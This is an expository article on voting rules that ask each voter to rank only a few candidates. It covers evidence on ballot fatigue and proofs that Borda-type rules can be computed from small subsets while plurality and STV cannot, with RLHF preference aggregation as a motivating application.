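# Voting rules that ask each voter about only a few candidates, and their use in aggregating human preferences for AI systems

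## Why voters cannot rank everything, and what a voting rule needs to know

A voting rule is a procedure that turns the preferences of many people into a single choice. Social choice theory, which studies such rules, usually assumes that every voter submits a complete ranking of the candidates. A candidate can be anything people choose among, such as a politician, a comment in an online debate, a film on a streaming service or a chatbot's answer. The assumption is reasonable for four politicians, but nobody can rank thousands of comments, so people who run systems with many candidates ask each participant about a few of them and try to infer what the whole group would choose. Polis, a platform where participants vote on one another's short opinions, works this way. So does reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model using a reward function fitted to people's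 comparisons of its outputs.

Throughout, m is the number of candidates, n is the number of voters and t is the number of candidates shown in one question. Ranking every candidate quickly becomes impractical as m grows. There are m! possible rankings of m candidates, where m! is m × (m−1) × … × 1. The question "which of these two do you prefer?" has two possible answers, so k such questions can distinguish at most 2^k rankings. A voter who builds a full ranking from these comparisons therefore needs at least log₂(m!) of them in the worst case. That comes to 22 comparisons for ten candidates, 525 for a hundred and about 8,530 for a thousand. At ten seconds per comparison, ranking a thousand candidates would take nearly 24 hours without a break.

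### One election, five ways to count it

Suppose ten voters rank three candidates, A, B and C. Five rank them A, B, C. One ranks them A, C, B. Four rank them B, C, A.

The profile of this election is the share of the population that holds each possible ranking: 50% for A, B, C; 10% for A, C, B; 40% for B, C, A; and zero for the other three. The profile omits which voter holds which ranking, but this doesn't affect the rules below because they all treat voters alike.

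A positional scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking and elects the candidate with the most points. With m candidates, a list of m numbers, one for each place, defines the rule. Plurality uses (1, 0, …, 0), so it counts only first places. Veto uses (0, …, 0, −1), so a candidate loses a point for each last place. The Borda count uses (m−1, m−2, …, 0), which with three candidates means two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Adding the same number to every entry, or multiplying every entry by the same positive number, never changes who wins, so veto could also give one point for every place except the last.

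In each round, the single transferable vote (STV) removes the candidate with the fewest first places and moves the candidates below it up one place in every ranking. This repeats until one candidate is left. Americans call this single-winner version instant-runoff or ranked-choice voting. In the example, C has no first places and is removed in the first round, which leaves A against B.

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote. An election may not have one. If three voters hold the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then different majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so every candidate loses to another. In the ten-voter election, A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both B and C by 6 to 4, while B beats C by 9 to 1.

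| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 6 | 4 | 0 | A |
| Veto (minus last places) | −4 | −1 | −5 | B |
| Borda count | 12 | 13 | 5 | B |
| STV, second round | 6 | 4 | out | A |
| Head-to-head contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |

So A has an outright majority of first places and still loses the Borda count by a point, because four voters put A last and only one puts B last. The rules use different parts of the same ballots. Plurality uses only each voter's first place, and veto uses only the last. The Borda count uses every place. STV recounts first places after each candidate is removed, so what it needs from a voter depends on how everyone else voted. The Condorcet winner depends only on majorities between pairs. The case for asking voters for less is that partial information may be enough to reach the correct decision, as *Incomplete information and communication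 in voting*, a chapter in the 2016 *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, points out.

### What people do with long ballots

Voters struggle with far fewer than a thousand candidates. *Vote Choice in Complex Electoral Environments* (Cunow, 2014) reports an online experiment in which about 4,000 Brazilian voters were randomly assigned ballots of 3, 6 or 12 invented candidates. Before voting, participants could click through to the candidates' biographies and policy positions, and the software recorded whether they did. About 37% of those with 3 candidates never opened the policy positions, compared with nearly half of those with 12. The measure was lenient, since opening the page for a second counted as looking.

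Going from 3 candidates to 6 was enough to change how people chose. The software shuffled the order of the candidates for each participant, so ballot position carried no information about quality. With 3 candidates, the order made no detectable difference. With 6, the first and last places drew extra votes, and with 12 the first two places did. Cunow then asked each participant to choose between the candidate they had just voted for and one other from the same ballot. Few people switched after a ballot of 3, but nearly 20% did after a ballot of 12. Yet those who saw more candidates reported being slightly more satisfied with their choice, so asking people is probably not a good way to find out whether they coped. *Less is more* (Cunow, Desposato and colleagues, 2021) reported the same pattern from a survey experiment. With many options, people learned less, relied more on meaningless cues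 and made more errors.

Other people decline to choose. In a face-to-face survey of 1,200 adults in São Paulo, Cunow again varied the number of invented candidates and let people abstain. When the profiles had no party labels, the abstention rate was nearly 70% higher in relative terms with 12 candidates than with 3. Party labels reduced abstention, but it still rose with the number of candidates.

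In all of these experiments, participants chose a single candidate. Ranking twelve is surely harder, so if anything the results understate the problem for a rule that requires full rankings. The participants were also Brazilians, who are used to ballots with dozens or hundreds of names.

Under STV, a ballot is "exhausted" and stops counting once every candidate it ranks has been eliminated. Burnett and Kogan (2015), in *Ballot (and voter) “exhaustion” under Instant Runoff Voting*, examined images of more than 600,000 ballots from four American local elections that let voters rank at most three candidates. The share of exhausted ballots ranged from 9.6% in San Leandro, which had five candidates, to 27.1% in San Francisco, which had sixteen. None of the four winners finished with a majority of all the valid votes.

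A ballot can be exhausted because the rules limit how many candidates a voter may rank, or because the voter ranks fewer than the rules allow. In San Francisco, 60% of the exhausted ballots listed three different candidates, so the three-name limit accounted for much of the exhaustion there. In Pierce County, Washington, ranking three of the four candidates guaranteed a say in the final round, but barely half the voters ranked three, and about 80% of the exhausted ballots named only one. Removing the limit does not make voters rank everyone. Portland, Maine, let voters rank all 15 candidates for mayor in 2011, and almost 18% of valid ballots were still exhausted before the final round.

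When an election fills several seats, a ballot can help elect someone before it is exhausted. McCune and Naber (2026), in *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections*, studied 1,070 Scottish council elections and found that 27.9% of ballots were exhausted by the end of the count, but only 7.1% of the voting weight, because many of those ballots had already helped to elect somebody. When they filled in the missing ranks in proportion to how other voters had ranked the candidates, 3.5% of seats changed hands. Short ballots therefore often do little harm to the result, but they are still evidence that a large share of voters stop early when they could rank everyone, even in elections with three to fourteen candidates.

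### Asking about a few candidates at a time

If people can rank only a few candidates, we can ask each person about a few and ask different people about different ones. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) formalises this idea. A subset query asks for a ranking of only t of the m candidates, where t is smaller than m. In the idealised model, the query returns the exact share of the population that holds each possible ranking of those t candidates. With t = 2, it is a pairwise comparison. In the ten-voter election, the query {B, C} returns that 90% prefer B to C, and the queries {A, B} and {A, C} each return that 60% prefer A. The questioner may ask any number of queries and may choose each one based on earlier answers, which is called adaptive questioning. A smaller query adds no information to a larger one that contains it, since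 the answer for {A, B, C} already includes the answer for {A, B}.

A real platform has to estimate the shares from random visitors, who each rank the t candidates on the screen and leave, so its estimates have sampling error. Suppose a large population splits 60 to 40 between A and B, as in the example. In a random sample of ten people, A will fail to come out ahead more than a third of the time. With a hundred people, that happens about 3 times in 100, and with a thousand it practically never happens. Closer contests need more people, and there may be many contests to ask about (a thousand candidates make 499,500 pairs), but the remedy in every case is to collect more answers.

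Missing information is a different problem, and collecting more answers does not solve it. The ten voters above can be compared with another ten, of whom five rank A > B > C, one ranks B > A > C, three rank B > C > A, and one ranks C > A > B. In both groups, A beats B by 6 to 4, A beats C by 6 to 4, and B beats C by 9 to 1. But A, B and C get 5, 4 and 1 first places in the second group, compared with 6, 4 and 0 in the first. Someone who asked every voter every pairwise question but kept only the totals could not tell the two elections apart.

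Such profiles are indistinguishable, meaning that every question of the permitted kind gets the same answers under both. In this pair the difference is harmless under plurality, because A wins in both profiles. But if two indistinguishable profiles have no winner in common under some rule, no method of asking permitted questions can always find that rule's winner, however many voters it asks. The method would have to choose the same candidate for both profiles, or choose at random with the same probabilities, so it cannot always be right about both.

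The idealised model separates these two problems. A questioner learns strictly more from exact shares than from any sample, so whatever is impossible with exact shares is also impossible in practice. But even when exact shares are enough to determine the winner, finding that winner in practice may take more questions than anyone could ask.

### Two older ways of posing the problem

For two decades before that, computer scientists had been studying how little information a voting rule needs from voters. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, measured each rule by the number of bits that voters must send to a central authority in the worst case, using the procedure that finds the correct winner with the fewest bits. They did not count messages sent to the voters.

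Plurality requires the fewest bits by this measure. Each voter names one candidate, which takes about log₂ m bits, or 10 bits when m is 1,000. The Borda count is among the rules that require the most, since in the worst case voters must send nearly their entire rankings. A full ranking of 1,000 candidates takes 8,530 bits, as calculated earlier.

STV falls in between. Each voter first names a favourite. When a candidate is eliminated, only that candidate's supporters name a new favourite among those who remain. With k candidates left, the weakest has at most n/k supporters, so there are at most n/m + n/(m−1) + … + n/2 follow-up messages, which is less than n times the natural logarithm of m. Each message takes about log₂ m bits, so the total grows like n(log m)². Conitzer and Sandholm could not show that this was the best possible. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (de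 Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026) proved that it is, up to a constant factor. The proof uses a very large family of profiles that all elect the same candidate, but in which combining some votes from one profile with the rest from another can elect someone else. If a procedure received the same messages from two of these profiles, it would also receive them from the mixture and announce the wrong winner. It therefore has to distinguish every profile in the family, which takes many bits because the family is so large.

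However, counting bits leaves out the effort voters spend working out their own rankings. Naming your favourite among a thousand comments takes only 10 bits, but you have to read all thousand first. A subset query limits the reading, which is the part people find hard, and there is no reason to expect that rules that need few bits will also need little reading.

The other approach is to work out what already follows from the incomplete ballots. Konczak and Lang, in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, call a candidate a necessary winner if they win however the missing parts are filled in, and a possible winner if they win for at least one way of filling them in. Suppose that in the ten-voter election the six supporters of A have voted and the other four have not. Under plurality, A is already a necessary winner, with six of the ten first places. Under the Borda count, A has 12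 points, B has 5 and C has 1, and the four remaining ballots can add at most 8 points to any candidate. C can reach only 9, so C cannot win. If all four voters put B first and A last, B finishes with 13 points and beats A, who stays on 12. A and B are therefore both possible winners but neither is a necessary winner, so the organisers still need the four missing ballots.

Finding the possible winners can take a lot of computation. Konczak and Lang proposed a fast method for every positional scoring rule, which worked by comparing a candidate's highest possible score with each rival's lowest. Later researchers corrected this, because there may be no single way of completing the ballots that produces all those scores at once.

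### Lighter questions

Between a full ranking and no question at all there is a good deal of room, and researchers and platforms have tried many ways of asking for less:

- Show each person a few candidates drawn at random and ask for a ranking of those few.
- Choose the subsets on purpose, ask for rankings of as many of them as necessary, and try to reconstruct a rule such as plurality or STV.
- Ask which of two candidates people prefer, and use the answers so far to pick the next pair.
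- Let people name only their favourites, or keep asking for the next name only until the winner is certain.
- Put one candidate forward and ask whether the person can suggest a better one.
- Ask very little, and look for a candidate who is provably not much worse than the best, on the assumption that people prefer whatever lies closer to them.
- Have people approve or reject a few items out of thousands, as on Polis.
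- Have people compare two answers from a language model, as in RLHF.
- Ask the same person for a second comparison, and keep the two answers together.

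## Ranking a small random subset: how the Borda winner can be found from pairs

The simplest way to ask voters for less is to show each one a few random candidates. This takes no planning, and the organiser doesn't have to guess which candidates matter. Hansen, in *The Random Pairs Voting Rule*, had each voter compare a fixed number of random pairs, and tested this on seven-candidate elections built from Yahoo! users' ratings of musicians. De Amorim, Costa and colleagues (2018), in *Random-Subset Voting*, made a similar proposal with random subsets. Hansen's simulations didn't establish which candidate the method selects as the number of voters grows. Bentert and Skowron (2020), in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, showed that if every voter compares one random pair, then with enough voters the candidate that wins the largest share of its comparisons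 is the Borda winner.

### The algorithm

The organiser first chooses t and a list of points a₁, a₂, …, a_t for the places within a set of t candidates. Then:

1. Each voter receives a random set of t candidates, with every such set equally likely, and ranks it.
2. The candidate in place k of that small ranking gets a_k points.
3. The organiser adds up each candidate's points and divides the total by the number of voters who ranked that candidate.
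4. The candidate with the highest average wins.

The division in step 3 matters because some candidates appear on more screens than others by chance. Without it, a mediocre candidate could win by appearing often. When t = 2, first place earns one point and second place earns none, so the average is the candidate's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won.

### Why pairs give the Borda count

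If a voter places a candidate jth in a full ranking of m candidates, that voter prefers j−1 candidates to it and prefers it to the other m−j. Against an opponent chosen uniformly at random from the other m−1 candidates, it therefore wins that voter's comparison with probability (m−j)/(m−1).

The numerator, m−j, is the number of points the Borda count awards for place j. Averaged over all n voters, the candidate's expected win rate is its Borda score divided by n(m−1). This divisor is the same for every candidate, so ranking candidates by expected win rate gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

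A candidate's Borda score on a ballot is the number of opponents it beats there, so its wins can be counted one at a time and on different voters' ballots. A voter who is shown one pair reports one win and one loss, whether the two candidates are adjacent in that voter's ranking or at opposite ends. This is far less information than a Borda ballot contains, and the missing comparisons are filled in only on average, because other voters with similar views are shown different pairs.

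In the ten-voter election, A beats both rivals by 60% to 40%, and B beats C by 90% to 10%. Suppose thirty visitors with the same mix of opinions arrive, ten for each pair, and their answers happen to match these shares exactly. A wins 6 comparisons against B and 6 against C, so 12 out of 20. B wins 4 and 9, so 13 out of 20. C wins 4 and 1, so 5 out of 20. These win counts equal the election's Borda scores, so B wins even though A is the Condorcet winner. Anyone who uses random pairs as a neutral shortcut is therefore using the Borda count, along with any drawbacks it has.

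The derivation assumes that all opponents are equally likely. Suppose a platform shows A twice as often as C. B then faces A in two of every three comparisons, and its win rate falls to (2 × 0.4 + 0.9)/3, about 57%. A wins 60% of the time against either opponent, so it now comes first, even though the voters' preferences are unchanged. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), which analyses training on human comparisons, allows for uneven draws by defining a candidate's score as its win rate against opponents in whatever proportions they appear. This score equals the Borda score only when the proportions are equal. An organiser who can't control the proportions can estimate the result for each pair separately and then give every pair the same weight, since a candidate's Borda score is the sum of its pairwise shares, multiplied by n.

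### The same score under other names

People outside voting theory have arrived at this score independently. In machine learning, *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) defines an item's score as its probability of beating another item chosen at random, and estimates it by using earlier results to choose each comparison.

The sociologists Salganik and Levy (2012, *Wiki surveys*) built a public website, All Our Ideas, around this method. Anyone can post a question with a list of possible answers. Visitors see two answers at a time and pick one or click "I can't decide". They can answer as many pairs as they like and add answers of their own. Each answer's score, from 0 to 100, is the estimated chance that a random respondent would prefer it to another answer chosen at random. Salganik and Levy list some practical advantages of pairs. Visitors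 have to set priorities, because they can't like everything equally. They also can't choose which pair they see, so anyone who wants to promote a favourite in a long list has to answer many questions before it appears.

The New York mayor's office used the site to collect ideas for a greener city. It started with 25 ideas, and in about four months 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and suggested 464 more ideas. If the city approved all the suggestions, the average idea appeared in about 130 pairs. By the calculation below, 130 independent comparisons estimate an idea's win rate only to within about 12 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

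Salganik and Levy fit a statistical model instead of using raw win rates. The model estimates how much each respondent values each idea, including ideas the respondent never saw, and assumes that the values people attach to any one idea are normally distributed. This makes better use of sparse data. It also accounts for some people answering far more questions than others and for ideas that nobody could vote on until someone suggested them, both of which violate the simple derivation. But the scores depend on the model being roughly right, whereas win rates from random pairs need no assumption about how preferences are distributed.

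### How many voters it takes

Suppose a candidate appears in N independent comparisons. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its observed win rate differs from its true win rate by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²), whatever the true rate is.

Suppose there are 21 candidates, each voter compares one random pair, and the target is an error of at most 0.01 with probability 0.999. Setting 2·exp(−2N × 0.0001) equal to 0.001 gives N = ln(2000)/0.0002, or about 38,000 comparisons involving a given candidate. A random pair includes that candidate with probability 2/21, so the organiser needs about 38,000 × 21/2, or roughly 400,000 voters.

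That covers a single candidate. For all 21 observed win rates to be within 0.01 of their true values, it is enough that each one falls outside that margin with probability at most 0.001/21. This modestly raises the requirement, to about 53,000 comparisons per candidate and 560,000 voters. The candidate with the highest observed rate then has a true win rate within 0.02 of the best, or 0.4 Borda points per voter on a scale that runs to 20.

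Bentert and Skowron say that 21 candidates require about 72,000 voters for an error of at most 1% of the candidate's score, with the same probability. This figure doesn't follow from their published bound, and it is too low. Among 72,000 random pairs, a candidate appears in about 6,900. If its true win rate is one half, a 1% error is 0.005, and its observed rate will be off by more than that about 40% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1.6 million voters would be enough.

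These targets are demanding. The number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the square of the tolerated error, so it falls quickly as the tolerance grows. With a tolerance of 0.05, about 22,000 voters are enough for all 21 candidates. Most elections also don't require a probability of 0.999, which helps explain why a few hundred voters were usually enough to elect a candidate with a good Borda score in Bentert and Skowron's simulations.

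A candidate with a good score is not necessarily the winner, however. When two candidates are almost level, the method picks either of them with nearly equal probability, and the smaller the gap, the more voters it takes to separate them. In a large population with the same opinions as the ten voters, B's win rate is 65% and A's is 60%. B will rank ahead of A if both estimates are within 2.5 points of the true rates. Ensuring this with probability 0.999 takes about 10,000 voters, even with only three candidates. If the gap were half as large, it would take about 40,000.

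The number of comparisons needed per candidate barely depends on m, but each pair covers only two candidates, so the number of voters grows in proportion to m. With a thousand candidates, estimating one win rate to within 0.01 would take 19 million voters. Almost no platform could get that many, which is a good reason to accept a larger error or ask each voter for more.

### Asking each voter for more

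Increasing t gets more information from each voter. If voters rank five candidates and a candidate gets one point for every opponent it beats within the set, the expected result is still the Borda order. Each voter covers five candidates instead of two, so the number of voters needed falls from 400,000 to about 160,000. The true number may be lower, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for each candidate meeting four opponents at once. But ranking five candidates takes up to seven comparisons, so each voter may do seven times the work to reduce the number of voters by a factor of 2.5. This makes sense when voters are scarce and patient, but pairs are probably better for a website with many visitors who leave after a few seconds.

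Each voter can also compare the candidates in several separate pairs. The error bound in *Distortion of AI Alignment* covers this case. Under that bound, asking each person about more pairs eventually stops helping, and then only adding people reduces the main part of the error, because even complete rankings from fifty people are still a sample of only fifty people.

A third option is to ask a coarser question about a larger set. In *Query-Based Committee Selection*, Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon (2026) studied questions that ask a voter to sort a set of candidates into ordered groups of fixed sizes, such as a better half and a worse half. Each question uses part of a limited budget, and the aim is to elect the candidates with the highest Borda scores to a committee. In simulations with several models of how preferences are distributed, splitting a set of candidates and then splitting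 the parts again gave the best results for the budget used.

The result depends on how much effort each question is assumed to take, which Zimet and colleagues derived from formulas rather than from watching people answer. In one formula, picking a favourite out of four counts as 1 unit of effort and picking the best two counts as 2. That seems reasonable, but it leaves out the effort of reading the candidates that the voter doesn't pick, and with long comments, reading may be most of the work. Another of their formulas adds effort for every candidate in the set, so it can account for reading, but somebody would still have to measure how much reading should count.

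### The Minimax variant

An organiser can also use random subsets to approximate Minimax, a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Minimax scores each candidate by its worst head-to-head result and elects the one with the highest score. Among the ten voters, A's worst result is 60%, B's is 40% (against A) and C's is 10% (against B), so A wins. A Condorcet winner always has the highest score because it gets more than half the votes even in its worst contest, while every other candidate gets less than half against it.

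In Bentert and Skowron's version, voters rank random sets of t candidates as before. For each pair of candidates, the organiser calculates the share of voters who preferred each one, among those who ranked both. A candidate's score is its lowest share against any opponent, leaving out opponents that no voter ranked alongside it.

Minimax takes far more data than the Borda count. Every comparison that involves a candidate helps to estimate its Borda score, which depends only on its overall win rate. Minimax needs a separate estimate for each pair, and a given pair appears in a voter's set with probability only t(t−1)/(m(m−1)). With 21 candidates and t = 2, that probability is 1 in 210, so estimating one pair's share to within 0.01 with probability 0.999 takes about 8 million voters. The Minimax estimate is also biased, because the lowest of a candidate's twenty noisy estimates tends to be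 lower than the lowest of the twenty true values. This bias is largest for candidates with several contests close to their worst.

Larger subsets help Minimax much more than they help Borda. Five candidates contain ten pairs, so going from t = 2 to t = 5 cuts the number of voters Minimax needs from 8 million to 800,000. That is a factor of ten, compared with two and a half for Borda. This fits the simulations, in which Minimax with 50 candidates needed about a thousand voters and sets of eight.

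### Which scoring rules larger subsets can reach

Larger subsets also open up other positional scoring rules. Write C(x, y) for the number of ways to choose y things out of x. Suppose a voter has a candidate in place j of the full ranking. For that candidate to come in place k of a set of t, the set must contain exactly k−1 of the j−1 candidates above it and t−k of the m−j candidates below it. The number of such sets is

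C(j−1, k−1) × C(m−j, t−k).

For fixed k, running j from 1 to m gives a list of m numbers, which is itself a scoring rule. It is the rule that results from giving one point for place k in the small set and nothing for any other place. (Dividing by C(m−1, t−1), the number of sets that contain the candidate, turns the counts into probabilities and changes no winner.) With four candidates and sets of three, the lists are:

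| Place within the set of three | 1st overall | 2nd overall | 3rd overall | 4th overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The second column, for example, describes a voter's second choice, which belongs to three sets of three candidates. It comes second in the two sets that also contain the voter's favourite, and first in the one that doesn't.

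If first, second and third place earn a₁, a₂ and a₃ points, the resulting scores are a₁ times the first row plus a₂ times the second plus a₃ times the third. One point for first place and half a point for second gives (3, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 1, 0) = (3, 2, 1, 0), which is the Borda count again. Three points for first place and half a point for second gives (9, 4, 1, 0), a rule that favours first choices more heavily. Pairs can't produce that rule, because with t = 2 the two rows are the Borda scores and their reverse, so every combination is the Borda count, its reverse or a rule under which all candidates tie.

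As a function of j, the formula above is a polynomial of degree t−1, with k−1 factors from the first term and t−k from the second. No list is a combination of the others, so the t lists can be combined to produce every polynomial of degree t−1 or less. With pairs, the points for successive places must therefore lie on a straight line, while with sets of three they can lie on a parabola, with sets of four on a cubic, and so on. Halpern and colleagues proved that no other way of using queries on subsets of size t can produce any other scoring rule.

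A rule outside this family may still be closely approximated by one inside it. The harmonic rule gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and these scores don't lie on any low-degree polynomial. Bentert and Skowron looked for the closest rule in the family for 50 candidates. The largest error at any place is 0.15 with t = 5, 0.03 with t = 10 and 0.0003 with t = 20.

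The last of these is excellent, but few voters would want to rank twenty candidates. Bentert and Skowron mention the common belief that people can manage between five and nine. The match at t = 5 is weaker than it appears. If the score for every place is off by at most 0.15, the chosen candidate's harmonic score per voter could be as much as 0.30 below the best, and the average candidate's score is only 0.09.

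The points that achieve this match are also peculiar. A voter's overall favourite comes first in every set that includes it, so a₁ must be at least 0.85 to be within 0.15 of 1. The voter's second choice comes first in 45 out of 49 sets that include it, because the favourite is usually missing, yet its average must not exceed 0.65. To bring the average down that far, a₂ must be −1.6 or lower. Coming second out of five would then earn fewer points than coming last. Such a wide spread of points makes each answer noisier, so more voters are needed to average out the noise. Bentert and Skowron's error bound doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a lower place never earns more points than a higher one.

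Plurality is even harder to reproduce because it gives no points for m−1 of the m places, and a nonzero polynomial with m−1 distinct roots has degree at least m−1. Sets of t candidates allow degree at most t−1, so the algorithm can reproduce plurality exactly only when t = m, which means asking every voter for a complete ranking.

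## Why plurality and the single transferable vote cannot be computed from subsets

Adding up points from random subsets reproduces plurality only when each subset contains every candidate. Halpern and colleagues proved that no other method can guarantee finding the plurality winner from smaller subsets, even if it chooses its questions adaptively or combines the answers in some way that isn't a scoring rule. With m candidates, even an algorithm that has exact answers about every set of m−1 candidates can't guarantee finding the winner with probability above 1/m, which is no better than picking a candidate at random. The same is true of STV.

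The Borda count can be computed from questions about pairs of candidates, but plurality requires questions about all m candidates, even though it needs far fewer bits from each voter than the Borda count does. A voter's favourite must beat all m−1 others on the same ballot, so a voter who has seen only some of the candidates can't be sure of naming their favourite. This alone doesn't prove that plurality can't be computed from subsets, since a voter who has seen only two candidates can't report a Borda score either. An organiser can still compute Borda scores by combining many such voters' answers, but can't recover first-place counts this way.

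### Three candidates

Suppose four voters rank candidates A, B, and C in the orders ABC, ACB, BCA, and CBA. Every pair of candidates ties 2 to 2, but A wins under plurality because A has two first places while B and C have one each.

If we swap A and B on all four ballots, every pair still ties, but B wins. If we instead swap A and C, every pair still ties, but C wins. An algorithm that asks only pairwise questions gets the same three ties from all three electorates, so it must choose each candidate with the same probability in all three. Those probabilities add up to 1, so it chooses at least one candidate with probability 1/3 or less. In the electorate where that candidate wins, the algorithm is right at most a third of the time.

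Ties make the example tidy, but they aren't essential. Here are two groups of ten voters:

| Ranking | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 2 |

In both groups, B beats A and C by 6 to 4 each, and A and C tie, so pairwise totals can't distinguish the two groups. B is a compromise candidate in the first group, where two people rank it first, fewer than for either rival, and nobody ranks it last. B is divisive in the second group, where six people rank it first and four rank it last.

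Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026) start from the same observation in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*. One of their measures of how much a population disagrees about a candidate is the variance of the candidate's place across voters. B's average place is 1.8 in both groups above, but the variance is 0.16 in the first and 0.96 in the second. They prove that this variance can't be calculated from pairs but can be calculated from sets of three, however many candidates there are. Plurality is much harder to calculate from small sets.

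### Hiding the difference in an odd or even number

To defeat questions about m−1 candidates, Halpern and colleagues build an electorate around two candidates, A and B, who always stand next to each other. The following recipe generates each ballot:

1. Toss a fair coin for every candidate except A and B. Those that come up heads form a set S.
2. Put the members of S at the top of the ballot, in random order.
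3. Put A and B next. If S has an even number of members, A goes above B. If it has an odd number, B goes above A.
4. Put the remaining candidates at the bottom, in random order.

A comes first only when S is empty, which has probability 1/2^(m−2). Because zero is even, A is then ranked above B, so B never comes first. Swapping A and B on every ballot gives a second electorate, in which B sometimes comes first and A never does. The two electorates differ in their first places, but they give the same distribution of answers to any question that leaves out a candidate.

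If the question leaves out A or B, the answer can't reveal which of the two is higher, because the one that remains is ranked directly below S either way. If the question leaves out another candidate, D, the answer shows which of the remaining candidates are above A and B but not whether D is. A fair coin, independent of everything visible, decides whether D is in S, so S is equally likely to have an even or an odd number of members. Whatever else a ballot shows, A is therefore above B exactly half the time, both before and after the exchange.

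With four candidates, eight voters are enough to represent the recipe exactly:

| Members of S | Ballots |
|---|---|
| None | A B C D and A B D C |
| C | C B A D, twice |
| D | D B A C, twice |
| C and D | C D A B and D C A B |

If an organiser asks these voters to rank A, B and C, two answer A B C, two B A C, two C A B and two C B A. Exchanging A and B leaves that list unchanged. The same is true of the answers to the other three questions about three candidates, although two voters rank A first among all the candidates and none rank B first.

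This pair of electorates doesn't yet prove the theorem, since C and D have three first places each and would beat both A and B. To complete the proof, we divide a large population into m! equal groups, one for each way of assigning the candidates to the roles in the recipe, and have each group vote according to its own assignment. By symmetry, every ranking is then equally common. We then choose a candidate X to favour and, in every group where X plays the role of B, exchange the candidates playing A and B. No group's answers change, so the population's answers don't change either. But X now has more first places, and every other candidate has slightly fewer.

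Repeating this for each choice of X gives m electorates with m different plurality winners. In each electorate, voters asked to rank any set of m−1 or fewer candidates give every possible order equally often. As with three candidates, the algorithm cannot distinguish the electorates, so in at least one of them it finds the winner with probability at most 1/m.

The favoured candidate's share of first places is 1/m + 1/(m × 2^(m−2)). With three candidates, this share is one half, and the construction yields the four ballots from the start of the section. With four candidates, it is about 31%, against 23% for each rival.

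### Exactly which scoring rules survive

The same electorates show which positional scoring rules can be computed from sets of t candidates. The previous section described t lists of points, one for each place in a set, and showed that an organiser can compute any rule that combines them. Other scoring rules cannot be computed from such sets, and their best possible guarantee drops immediately to 1/m. The proof compares the sizes of two spaces of lists.

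On each ballot, t+1 of the candidates, including A and B, form a block ordered by the recipe. The other m−t−1 candidates are in the same order on every ballot, with the block inserted after the first i−1 of them. Letting i range from 1 to m−t gives m−t electorates. A question about t candidates always leaves out at least one member of the block, so it can't detect an exchange of A and B in any of these electorates.

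A computable rule must therefore give A and B equal scores in each of these electorates. Otherwise, reassigning the candidates' roles would again produce m indistinguishable electorates with m different winners. Each electorate imposes one linear equation on the rule's m points. These equations are independent, because in electorate i neither A nor B ever ranks above place i, and A takes place i more often than B does. There are m−t equations, so the lists of m points that satisfy all of them form a space of dimension t. The t subset lists satisfy every equation and are independent, so they span that space.

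These equations have a simple form. In the recipe, A's share of each place minus B's is proportional to a row of Pascal's triangle with alternating signs. For sets of three, the requirement on any four successive places is

w₁ − 3w₂ + 3w₃ − w₄ = 0,

where w₁ to w₄ are the points for those places. With four candidates there is only this one equation, and it takes seconds to check a rule against it. The Borda count gives 3 − 6 + 3 − 0 = 0 and passes. So does (9, 4, 1, 0), the rule from the previous section that favours first choices. Plurality gives 1 and fails. Veto, written as (1, 1, 1, 0), also gives 1. For pairs the equation is w₁ − 2w₂ + w₃ = 0, which forces equal steps between places, as in the Borda count.

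A rule that counts how many voters place a candidate in their top k fails the test for sets of m−1 candidates, for every k from 1 to m−1. Ouaguenouni and colleagues likewise place all these rules, together with STV, at the top of their classification, where only questions about all m candidates suffice. They place the Borda count and Minimax at the bottom, where questions about pairs suffice. Their data record only which candidate comes first in each subset, which is less than a subset query returns, so the result of Halpern and colleagues is stronger where the two overlap.

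Their work suggests a way to think about the computable rules, based on how a candidate's places are distributed across voters. Pairs reveal the candidate's average place. Sets of three also reveal the variance, sets of four the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is), and each further candidate in the set adds one more such summary. Plurality depends on the share of voters who rank the candidate first. With m candidates, fixing that share generally requires m−1 summaries, and sets of t supply only t−1.

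The results of the computable rules are not, in general, a strong guide to the plurality result. *Voting, the symmetric group, and representation theory* (Daugherty, Eustis and colleagues, 2007) extends a theorem by the mathematician Donald Saari, which implies that a candidate can win the Borda count and come last under plurality, with the other candidates in any order under either rule. The paper also reproduces an example of his with eleven voters and three candidates, in which plurality, veto and the Borda count each elect a different candidate. The extended theorem concerns the scores that different rules produce. The impossibility result for subsets is broader because it covers anything an algorithm could calculate from the voters' answers, including how support for one candidate is related to support for another.

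### The single transferable vote

STV doesn't assign points to ranking positions, so the characterisation doesn't apply to it directly. But its first elimination depends on first-place votes, and a single elimination can decide who wins.

Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, C, B; B, A, C; and C, B, A. Two more voters join them, and there are three possibilities for who they are:

| The two extra ballots | First places (A, B, C) | Eliminated first | Final round |
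|---|---|---|---|
| B A C and C A B | 1, 2, 2 | A | C beats B, 3 to 2 |
| A B C and C B A | 2, 1, 2 | B | A beats C, 3 to 2 |
| A C B and B C A | 2, 2, 1 | C | B beats A, 3 to 2 |

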